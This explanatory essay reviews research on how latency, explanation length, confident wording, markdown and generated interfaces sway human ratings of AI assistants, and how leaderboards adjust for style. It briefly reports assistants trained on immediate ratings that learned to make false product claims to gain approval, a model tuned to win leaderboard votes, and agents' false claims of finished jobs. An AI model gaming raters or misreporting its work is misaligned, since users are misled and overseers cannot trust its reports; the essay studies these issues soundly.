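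The test also assumes that the brand's true value is the same for experts and everyone else. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails if believing in a brand makes a painkiller work better, because telling shoppers about the active ingredient could then reduce their pain relief as well as save them money.

Even when polish is a reliable sign of quality, an answer can be good without it. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2019) models a job market like Spence's, except that some employers can partly judge applicants for themselves. Some able workers then don't get a degree to signal their ability, and the better-informed employers hire them. Similarly, a lawyer may recognise that a plain answer is sound, while a tenant might pass it over for one with headings.

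If lawyers and tenants preferred different summaries of the same lease, that would be a reason to suspect the tenants were judging by layout. But their preferences could also differ because the two groups need different things. A lawyer may want the exact wording of the repainting clause in a dense paragraph, while a tenant may be better served by a short list of what to do before moving out.

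## How does presentation change the way people rate AI assistants?

People rate an AI assistant's answers higher when they come with a longer explanation, more confident wording or a longer wait, even when the answers are no better. They also prefer text with headings to plain text, and interactive pages to either, often by wide margins. Researchers have rarely tested whether people get more done with the formats they prefer, so it is unclear how much of the preference is a mistake. Some public leaderboards now adjust for length and formatting. These adjustments change the ranks of several models but cannot distinguish helpful formatting from misleading formatting.

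### Waiting for an answer

A delay before an answer doesn't change its content, so if the delay changes people's opinion of the answer, they must be inferring something from it. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o through a chat page that delayed every answer by 2, 9 or 20 seconds, after which the text appeared at the same speed for everyone. Each person did three tasks. Some people produced new text, such as a slogan, and others worked on advice, such as tips for a coworker who couldn't concentrate at home. Afterwards they rated the assistant's answers on seven qualities, using a seven-point scale.

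People who waited two seconds for answers rated them less thoughtful (5.76) than people who waited nine seconds (6.09) or twenty (6.11). They also rated the answers less useful (6.19) than the nine-second group did (6.44). NYU Tandon's own summary, *Faster Isn't Better*, reports that nine seconds produced the highest usefulness ratings, but the experiment found no reliable difference between nine seconds and twenty.

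Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, nearly half said it made little or no difference, and 14% suspected a technical problem. Those who thought the AI was thinking longer were mistaken, because the delay was artificial and the same model answered everyone. It is reasonable to take a pause as a sign of thought in a person, and it can be reasonable with an AI model too, since a model that reasons at length before answering takes longer. Tan and colleagues also mention a study of image generators in which users sometimes rated identical pictures higher after a longer wait.

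The effect was narrow. Waiting made no detectable difference to ratings of clarity, relevance or trust, or to how often people wrote prompts or copied the assistant's text. A halo effect would have raised most of these ratings. The pattern looks more like a stereotype about pauses, since thoughtfulness is the quality a pause most obviously suggests.

The difference was also modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations for both thoughtfulness and usefulness. When researchers test seven qualities, one may differ by chance. A strict correction for this would require p to be below about 0.007, which thoughtfulness just about meets (p = 0.007) but usefulness does not (p = 0.028).

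The researchers also dropped 63 people whose typical wait ran more than 20% over the assigned one. This rule allowed the two-second group 0.4 extra seconds and the twenty-second group four, so it probably removed more people from the two-second group. If long or complicated requests caused the overruns, the people left in that group may have differed from the others. The researchers didn't measure the quality of the slogans and advice that people handed in, so the experiment can't show whether waiting helped or hurt their work.

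### Longer and more confident explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the probability that an AI model's answer was right. In the experiment on presentation, 179 people each judged 40 answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions. The researchers kept each answer fixed and changed the text around it. The shortest version was one sentence of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Short explanations were typically 24 to 34 words long, and long ones 64 to 115.

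People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with no explanation, and more confident still when the explanation was long. To check whether the extra text helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, Steyvers and colleagues used a measure called the AUC:

AUC = P(a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one).

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect judgement gives 1. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one. The long explanations therefore made people more confident but no better at picking out the errors.

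Wording also had a strong effect on trust. People trusted an answer most when the explanation began "I am sure", less when it began "I am somewhat sure", and least when it began "I am not sure". The researchers assigned these phrases regardless of how likely the model was to be right. To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, they then kept only the ratings in which the two agreed. In those ratings, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the models' ordinary explanations. Confident wording can therefore be a useful sign of quality if developers tie it to the model's chance of being correct.

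Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people judge the model more accurately, but it did not improve the answers they gave after seeing the model's in the multiple-choice experiments. Most of them did not know the subjects. They went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

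The study used old models: GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini. The researchers also chose questions across the full range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. If an assistant were right 95% of the time, the extra confidence people get from a long explanation would often be justified, although the explanation might still not help them spot the wrong answers.

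*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar gap in a smaller experiment with a different task. In it, 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, with and without seeing the model's explanations of its earlier answers. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of five, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance across 700 questions. Fluent lectures had a similar effect on students.

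Both experiments added words, and an explanation is partly content, so neither tested presentation alone. Experiments that change only the headings or lists in an AI answer, without affecting its accuracy, are hard to find. In the closest one, Leviathan and colleagues found that raters overwhelmingly preferred markdown to plain text, but the researchers did not check whether the answers were correct.

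### Interactive pages and adjustable answers

Leviathan and colleagues ran that comparison as part of testing a system in which a language model builds a web page for each question, with images, animations and controls. Asked to explain fractals in depth, the system produced a page where readers can build a Koch snowflake step by step with a slider and see how moving the mouse over one fractal changes another. A reader could plausibly learn things about fractals from this page that would be hard to get from a paragraph.

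Raters preferred the generated page to the markdown answer in 82.8% of comparisons and the markdown answer in 13.9%. On the information-seeking prompts, they preferred the generated page 90.5% of the time. They preferred pages built by hired web developers to the generated pages in 50.0% of comparisons and the generated pages in 35.3%.

These figures don't account for the system's main drawback, which is that a page often takes a minute or two to generate. The raters saw only finished pages. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that people tolerate a 20-second wait well, but not that they would wait two minutes for the answer to a simple question, such as whether 897 is prime. The study also recorded only preferences, so it didn't measure whether the sliders taught readers anything about fractals. A few questions afterwards would have tested this.

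Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, built a similar system and asked raters about seven qualities as well as their overall preference. On 100 test prompts, raters preferred the generated pages to chat answers from Claude 3.7 by 84% to 12%, and to chat answers from GPT-4o by 69% to 30%. Against GPT-4o, the pages' lead was largest for looks, at 80% to 13%, and much smaller for how efficiently people could reach their goals, at 54% to 41%. This is some evidence that raters' votes on each quality did not just reflect their overall preference. But the efficiency result also came from votes, and nobody timed the raters, so the pages' looks may have influenced some of those votes too.

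The comparison favoured the pages in several ways. A language model wrote the test prompts, and half of them asked for something interactive, such as a way to visualise a company's sales. The system could also produce several candidate pages, score them and improve the best one in up to five rounds. Claude included a document or small app in 26% of its chat answers, and the researchers removed these and kept only the text so that the chat answers would be comparable with one another. This may have left some answers incomplete.

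When 76 people compared the two formats on 380 questions of their own, the page's lead shrank. They preferred the page 50.8% of the time and the chat answer 41.1%, with the rest ties. This gap would be barely statistically significant even if the comparisons were independent, and they were not, because each person contributed five. Preferences also varied a lot between people. About 30% chose the page for at least four of their five questions, and 18% chose chat that often.

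The raters' comments show how polish could mask problems in an answer. Of the comments that mentioned credibility or professionalism, 86.5% favoured the generated page. Raters called it more professionally written or said it gave sounder advice, though many acknowledged that both versions answered the question reasonably well. Chen and colleagues warn that a polished, tool-like page may make people overconfident in answers that contain errors. Other comments point to a real benefit. One rater, assessing a training programme for health workers, said the page broke a complex problem into manageable steps. For simpler questions, some raters preferred the chat answer because the page was unnecessarily complex.

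A simpler option is to let readers adjust the answer. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) asked 16 people, mostly researchers, to explore scientific topics they knew little about. They used both an ordinary chat page and one with a slider that switched each answer between five levels of complexity, from college student to senior researcher. Thirteen liked the slider's flexibility. Seven told the chatbot what level they wanted, including four who had not yet seen the slider. Those four requests are better evidence of a real need than the praise for the slider.

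Current models do not control complexity reliably. Panigrahi and August had several models answer 98 scientific questions at five levels of complexity and checked whether each version used more jargon than the one a level below. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, increased jargon at every step for 46% of the questions and increased the amount of information at every step for only 33%. Models were much better at making each version longer, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did this at every step for 99% of the questions.

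Longer answers were sometimes simpler, because the model had explained what a technical term meant. This complicates any rule that treats length as padding. Newcomers need the extra sentences to follow the answer, though experts may find them tedious. The study was small, however, and its findings about users come from what they said about the slider, so it does not show whether they understood the topics better.

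### How style control works

These preferences also affect public rankings. LMSYS (2024), the research group then behind Chatbot Arena, introduced style control on 28 August 2024 to deal with this. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method. To the difference in strengths in the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, style control adds a term for each of four differences between the two answers:

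P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here *z*₁ is the difference in length, and *z*₂, *z*₃ and *z*₄ are the differences in headers, bold text and lists. Each γ measures how much voters favour that feature. The analyst estimates all the βs and γs together from the votes, then ranks the models by β alone.

For length, Li and colleagues divide the difference by the total:

z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

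Length here means the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a *z*₁ of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. This fits how the difference would look to readers, who are unlikely to notice 20 extra tokens in a long answer.

Suppose two models write equally good answers, but A's are usually twice as long as B's, so *z*₁ is about 0.33. If γ₁ is 1.2, the length term adds 0.4, and A wins about 60% of the votes. The ordinary formula would count the extra wins as strength and rate A about 70 points above B. With style control, the length term accounts for those wins, and the two models get equal ratings.

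In 2024, the change moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Li and colleagues found that length had the largest effect and formatting a smaller one. Leviathan and colleagues' raters reacted very strongly to formatting, but they were comparing responses that used markdown with responses that used none, which differ more than the responses of two chatbots that both write some headers and bold text.

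Style alone predicts votes moderately well. In *chatbot arena analysis*, the blogger ascl1u tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 votes from 11 features such as word count, bullet points and hedging, without using what the answers said, and got an AUC of 0.656. Better models may also write in a style that voters like, so the result doesn't show how many votes style decided.

### The Llama 4 episode

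In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models for anyone to download and promoted the high rank of one of them, Maverick, on the LMArena leaderboard. The ranked version, which Meta had labelled "experimental" and tuned for conversation, was different from the one people could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users noticed the public version lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled answers. LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version gave longer and more engaging answers than the public one.

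In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid testing customised versions, but that Meta failed to mention that the result did not apply to the public model. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions.

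The experimental version of Meta's Maverick model fell from second place to fifth when style control was switched on, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. AI News reports that several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked above the public version.

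The two drops are very different in size. If the experimental version's advantage had come mainly from length, headers, bold text and lists, adjusting for them should have brought it much closer to the public version. Most of the advantage apparently came from something else, perhaps its emoji and enthusiasm, or answers that really were better suited to conversation. The comparison is rough because, when models are closely matched, a small gap in score can mean a difference of many places in the ranking. Still, it shows that a developer can tune a model to win votes in ways the four style terms don't capture.

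Leaderboards can adjust ratings for more features of presentation. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, describes sentiment control, which adjusts for emotional tone. They present it after observing that recent models seem more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. But an adjustment can only cover features that somebody has thought to measure, and developers who want votes can switch to others.

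The more direct remedy was to restrict which models could enter. Under LMArena's leaderboard policy, updated in September 2025, the leaderboard includes only models that are generally available (LMArena, 2025). This does not make votes less sensitive to style, but it means that readers who choose a model by its rank can use the same model that voters rated.

### Leaderboards since then

In September 2025 the data company Scale AI launched a similar leaderboard, on which people occasionally compare the assistant they are using with another chosen at random. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to prefer answers that had more formatting or took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people associate a wait with deeper thought, which agrees with Tan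 and colleagues' experiment, but it adds that some unmeasured difference between the answers could explain the preference for slower ones.

The table shows how six of the models ranked with no adjustment, after adjusting for each feature separately, and after adjusting for all three together. Models share a rank when the votes are not enough to tell which is better.

| Model | No adjustment | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
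|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, ranked first on the raw votes but fell to fourth once Scale AI adjusted for length, and GPT-5 Chat moved into first. Which of the two was the users' favourite depends on whether a long answer counts as part of what they liked.

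Adjusting ratings for formatting is most clearly justified in cases like OpenAI's o3. Through the API that Scale AI used, o3 often returned plain text without markdown, and it ranked low. The missing markdown is little evidence of how well o3 reasons, and a developer who wanted headings could have asked for them in the instructions. Adjusting for markdown alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth, but with all three adjustments it was ninth again.

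It is less clear whether ratings should be adjusted for loading time. Claude Opus 4.1 takes longer to answer when it uses extended thinking, and adjusting for loading time alone dropped that version from second place to seventh. The adjustment makes sense if users only imagined that slower answers were more thoughtful. But the thinking versions of Claude models beat the ordinary ones on harder prompts, which were a small part of the total, so some slower answers may have won votes because they were better.

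According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena (formerly LMArena) reported in August 2025 that response style affects votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat, and set its search leaderboard to show the Bradley–Terry ranking without style control by default. This implies that style control was by then the default for ordinary chat.

In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two models. The votes showed two further biases. People favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to its formula.

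Arena has also started to rank models on longer tasks. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, uses signals such as whether people download the files an assistant makes, express disapproval or have to retry. In October 2026 it added an index of failures that includes unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a job. These measures are closer to actual usability than a vote cast after reading two answers, but they can still reflect presentation, since someone may download a report because it looks finished and find the mistakes in it later.

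### What style control cannot separate

Each γ in the formula measures how much a feature raises an answer's chance of winning, whatever the reason. Numbered lists may win votes by helping readers, by pleasing them, or by making a wrong answer look checked, and style control removes all three effects. A model therefore loses credit for using lists in ways that help readers, which is the ability *MDEval* tries to measure.

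The adjustment also uses a single γ for every kind of prompt. A list that helps someone follow a recipe may be out of place in a letter of condolence. If voters prefer lists in recipes but dislike them in letters, the estimated γ could be near zero, and the adjustment would leave both kinds of vote almost unchanged.

Length may also be standing in for substance. Li and colleagues call their analysis observational and give the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Suppose voters respond to length *z* with weight γ, and to the extra substance *q* in an answer with weight θ. If *q* rises with length, so that *q* is about δ*z*, a formula that includes only length will estimate

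γ + θδ,

where θδ is credit that voters gave for substance. With γ = 0.3 and θδ = 0.5, style control would remove 0.8 for each unit of length, although only 0.3 came from liking long answers. Models that write long answers because they are thorough would then rank too low.

Models' formatting habits add to the difficulty. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that each model has a distinctive pattern of markdown. ChatGPT often used headers and put key points in bold, while Claude used simpler lists and wrote many answers without headers or bold text. If one model always wrote five headers and its rival always wrote none, we could not tell from the votes alone whether the first won because of its headers or its content. The formula has to rely on comparisons in which models depart from their habits, which may happen mainly on unusual prompts.

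Style control also assumes that a list adds the same amount to an answer whether the answer is right or wrong. Masking would break this assumption by making a list help wrong answers more than right ones. An average adjustment would then take too little from tidy wrong answers and too much from tidy right ones. The formula can't correct for this because the voting data doesn't include which answers were correct. Li and colleagues wrote that they hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown, which would at least show how each feature affects votes when nothing else changes.

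People choosing an assistant may reasonably want either ranking. Someone who reads answers on screen and likes them laid out in sections has little reason to use the adjusted ranking, which removes the value of layout. The adjusted ranking may better suit someone who pastes answers into plain-text emails, where the headings and bold type would be lost anyway.

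## How could one tell whether polish helps an AI assistant's users or hides its errors?

The most direct test is to show people correct and wrong answers, each in plain and polished form, and record which ones they accept. If polish helps, people will be better at telling correct answers from wrong ones when the answers are polished. If it hides errors, they will be worse at it, and if it only makes them more trusting, they will accept more of both. Researchers have run similar experiments with explanations and confidence labels, but rarely with layout alone. Studies of cash machines and wine can't replace such an experiment, because AI answers differ from those products in ways that could make polish hide more errors or fewer.

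### Why AI answers may hide errors better

People rated the faulty patient portal and coffee machine after running into their faults, but they usually vote on an AI answer before acting on it. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, argues that LMArena's voters therefore reward formatting and confidence over facts. In one of its examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. A cook who relied on the answer would soon notice the error, but voters could choose it without testing it. Surge AI promotes a rival leaderboard, and a few chosen examples can't show how common such votes are or whether formatting decided them.

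If voters rely on appearance when they can't check an answer, formatting should matter most on subjects that are hard to check. In the French Compar:IA votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 44% higher odds of winning on legal questions and 36% on health, compared with 24% on cooking. But the increase was only 17% on business and finance, where answers are also hard to check, and Zilinskas and colleagues warn that the estimates for smaller subjects are too imprecise to rank.

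People can also miss errors while they work with an answer. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), researchers planted errors in an assistant's responses. Participants agreed with the faulty paragraph 24% of the time when they reported noticing the error and 92% of the time when they didn't. Those who only suspected that something was wrong still agreed 90% of the time. People who notice errors may also know more about the subject, so noticing may not explain the whole gap.

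Some of the assistants in that experiment asked clarifying questions first. Their users pointed out 23% of the errors close to what the assistant had asked about, and 37% of the others. Perhaps users assumed that the assistant had already dealt with those topics. If so, asking questions had an effect similar to that of good layout.

Finally, unlike the can openers, assistants are trained on ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models as shopping assistants, using a larger language model to play the shopper and rate the conversations. When it rated them immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. One model learned to claim that televisions had 8K screens when they didn't.

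Liang and colleagues explain that an immediate rating depends on what the rater expects to happen, and that the assistant's answer can change that expectation. Their models gained approval through false claims rather than formatting, but immediate ratings create the same incentive for both.

### Why they may hide errors less

A heading helps readers by showing what the next paragraph is about, whereas the colour of a can opener's handle doesn't help anyone open a tin. Zilinskas and colleagues compare markdown to signalling, educational psychologists' term for marking the important parts of a lesson with headings, emphasis or pointers. They cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which signalling helped people remember and apply what they learned and reduced the mental effort they reported. They add that learning from a lesson is not the same as choosing between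 two answers. Still, the meta-analysis is better evidence of a real benefit than anything in the research on phone casings.

A fuller answer also gives readers more chances to catch a mistake. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), three of the 12 explanations written for wrong answers contained contradictory statements. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that explanations in that study made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike, while contradictions and links to sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. Layout might help too, since a wrong total is easier to spot in a table than in a paragraph.

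If formatting mainly hid weak models' errors, removing its influence from the Compar:IA ranking should bring the ranking closer to the results of capability tests. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the original and adjusted rankings with seven such tests, and the adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well with all seven. On the broadest test, which covered 38 of the models, the rank correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703. None of the differences was clearly distinguishable from chance, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that formatting mainly hides errors.

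People also use the same assistant repeatedly and may learn how far to trust it. In the Compar:IA data, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 7% higher odds when they voted after several. People who have seen more of a model's answers may rely less on formatting as a sign of quality. But users chose whether to continue, so those who did may already have differed from those who stopped.

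Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, note that experiments with a single conversation may underestimate an assistant's influence if trust grows with use, or overestimate it if people learn to recognise bad advice. They tested this by having participants answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an assistant. For the first four discussions, the researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never.

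When participants learned after each discussion whether they had been right, they trusted the consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and the consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, though Jones and colleagues describe the two as equally persuasive. Trust was high at the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

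So returning users do learn, but only if they find out about the mistakes. A cook will notice that the cakes keep collapsing, but a tenant may never discover that a lease summary was wrong. Regular users also have far more than five conversations a month, which gives them more chances to learn. But the errors of an assistant that is always wrong should be much easier to notice than those of a real one that is wrong occasionally.

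### Crossing polish with correctness

The four-version design from interface research would also work for AI answers, with a plain and a polished version of both a correct answer and a wrong one. The plain and polished versions of each answer would make the same claims, in the same words as far as possible. Each participant would see many questions, each with one of its four versions chosen at random. Participants would rate the clarity, accuracy and thoroughness of each answer separately, and would also make a decision, such as whether to use the answer or look for another.

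The decision is needed because ratings and behaviour don't always move together. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read texts about artificial sweeteners that language models had relayed to one another about a hundred times. They rated these texts more credible than the originals, but what they intended to do didn't change in proportion. In *PaperTrail* (2026), a study of 26 people, an interface that linked an AI's claims to evidence lowered participants' stated trust in the model by 0.44 standard deviations, but how much they relied on it didn't detectably change.

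Records of real conversations can't replace the experiment. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that these records preserve what users say next but mostly not what they believe or decide. Someone who thanks the assistant and leaves may have followed the advice or ignored it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the experiment gives these results:

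| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that users accept | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong answers that users accept | 40% | 60% |

A user decides rightly by accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one. If a share *p* of the assistant's answers is correct, *H* is the share of correct answers that users accept, and *F* the share of wrong ones, then

right decisions = *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*).

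If 80% of answers are correct, users make the right decision 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 68% of the time with plain answers and 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 76% of the time with polished ones. Polish raises this figure only by moving users towards accepting every answer without reading it, which would make them right 80% of the time.

Whether that is good for them depends on the assistant. Polish gains 15 percentage points on correct answers and loses 20 on wrong ones, so it helps only when

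0.15*p* > 0.20(1 − *p*),

which means when more than about 57% of answers are correct. If half of them are correct, polish lowers the share of right decisions from 65% to 62.5%.

The cost of each mistake matters as well. Rejecting a correct answer may cost a few minutes of extra searching, while accepting a wrong dose of medicine could cost far more. If accepting an error costs five times as much as any other mistake, polish helps only when

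0.15*p* > 5 × 0.20(1 − *p*),

or when more than about 87% of answers are correct. With the same assistant as before, correct 80% of the time, the mistakes in 100 plain answers would cost 24 + 5 × 8 = 64 units, and those in 100 polished answers 12 + 5 × 12 = 72. So polish gives users more right decisions and still leaves them worse off.

These results don't show whether polish changed how well people recognise errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates this ability from general willingness to accept. It assumes that each answer seems more or less sound to the reader, that correct answers seem sounder on average, and that the reader accepts any answer above some threshold. The measure of ability is

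*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. A *d′* of zero means that the reader can't tell correct answers from wrong ones at all. In the example,

plain: *d′* = 0.52 − (−0.25) ≈ 0.78

polished: *d′* = 1.04 − 0.25 ≈ 0.78

Users could tell right answers from wrong ones equally well in both conditions, so *d′* was the same. Polish only lowered their threshold for accepting an answer. If polish had hidden errors in particular, *d′* would have fallen, and it would have risen if polish had made errors easier to see, perhaps by laying out the steps of a calculation.

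*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that researchers who report only accuracy, or how often people agree with an AI, will miss such a shift. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) adds that accepting more advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person and can harm them when it is less accurate. A developer could therefore defend polish that raises trust without improving judgement, as long as the assistant is more accurate than its users. The same polish would do harm on a weaker model, or on subjects the assistant handles badly. The experimenter should also time people, because they may reach the same decision sooner with a polished answer, and *d′* doesn't measure that benefit.

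### The closest real experiment

Palod and colleagues varied both how an AI's answers were explained and whether they were correct. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from India's engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. The AI's answer was right for four and wrong for four, and participants earned $0.25 for each answer they judged correctly. Each of five groups saw the answers in a different form. I calculated *d′* from the acceptance rates the paper reports.

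| Shown with the answer | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for both sides improve people's judgement. The paper's figures support this only in part. Full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so *d′* was as high with full reasoning as with two-sided arguments.

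The experiment was also too small to be conclusive. Each group made only 200 judgements, so the difference between two values of *d′* has a standard error of about 0.25, and even the gap between 0.16 and 0.57 could be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 would take around 2,500 judgements per group, or about 300 people judging eight answers each.

Like the earlier experiments with explanations, this one didn't test layout alone. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), which varies the length and correctness of answers independently, notes that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to whether an answer comes in paragraphs or bullet points.

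### Rating again after use

A second test is to ask people to rate the assistant again once they know how things turned out. Liang and colleagues did this with 200 people, who used one of two shopping assistants to find a product that met a requirement. The researchers had trained one assistant on immediate ratings and the other on ratings that a simulated shopper gave after seeing the outcome of the purchase. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

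| Assistant trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. The purchases were imaginary, and the assistants differed in honesty, not layout, but the same procedure would work for testing polish. People could rate a plain or a polished guide to securing a bookcase against earthquakes, follow it, try to shake the bookcase loose, and then rate the guide again. If the polished guide had only looked better, its lead in the ratings should shrink.

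If users wouldn't find out for themselves whether an answer was right, the researcher has to tell them. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people saw correct or incorrect chatbot answers about gardening, maths or medicine, with or without labels showing the chatbot's confidence or its sources. They rated their trust before and after learning whether the answer was right. To show that polish hides errors, a similar study would have to find that trust in a wrong answer falls further when the answer is polished, because people would trust any answer less once they knew it was wrong.

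Surge AI's leaderboard asks expert graders which answer someone would still be glad of a month later. The wording of a question can change people's preferences. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), people's preference shifted from a chatbot towards a dashboard when they were asked which they would use if confidence mattered most. But a grader who has missed an error won't notice it just because the question asks about a month later.

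### Revealing the styling

The timing test from the vinegar-beer study could show whether people treat polish as evidence. Researchers would tell two groups that software had added headings and bold type to the answers at random, one group before reading and the other after reading but before rating. A third group would not be told.

If people lower their ratings of polished answers when they learn after reading that formatting is unrelated to accuracy, they probably took the formatting as a sign of quality. If they lower them only when told beforehand, the formatting probably affected how they read, for example by making them less careful. If learning it makes no difference, the formatting may have helped them, or they may have enjoyed it and seen no reason to change their ratings. Some people would lower a rating just to avoid looking gullible, so researchers should also check whether users'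 decisions change. Distrusting all polished answers equally would move users' threshold for accepting them back up but would not change *d′*, their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

The nearest results on AI answers concern authorship rather than style. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), people who correctly identified which answers came from a language model still rated them higher than therapists' answers. This suggests that their preference didn't depend on mistaking the model's answers for a therapist's. But the study didn't assign which people knew the source, so those who guessed correctly may have differed from the rest.

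### Comparing experts with novices

Experts' judgments could serve as a benchmark for novices' judgments, as the pharmacists' choice of headache remedies did for everyone else's. If polish makes novices accept wrong answers that experts reject whether polished or plain, the novices were probably relying on the polish.

*Style Over Substance* (2023), an early comparison of crowd workers and experts, found that experts were much better at spotting factual errors. Crowd workers' votes gave short, correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors a rating of 955, which means they would prefer the correct answer about 51% of the time. Experts also preferred longer answers more strongly than the crowd did, although this may be because longer answers told them more.

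More recent studies don't show a simple advantage for experts. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew the answer to a problem judged the AI correctly 80% of the time when they saw only its answer, and 64% when they also saw its full reasoning. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem improved from 47% to 59% with the reasoning. Explanations may therefore help novices and distract people who already know the answer, though the groups are small because the 200 judgements were divided by familiarity. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* reports that experts' thresholds shifted too.

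Experience with AI, as distinct from knowledge of the subject, seems to help a little. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when people were initially right and the AI was wrong, it misled those with AI experience 32.3% of the time and those without 40.2% of the time. People without AI experience who saw text explanations switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong and they were right (73.3%) as when it was right and they were wrong (76.7%).

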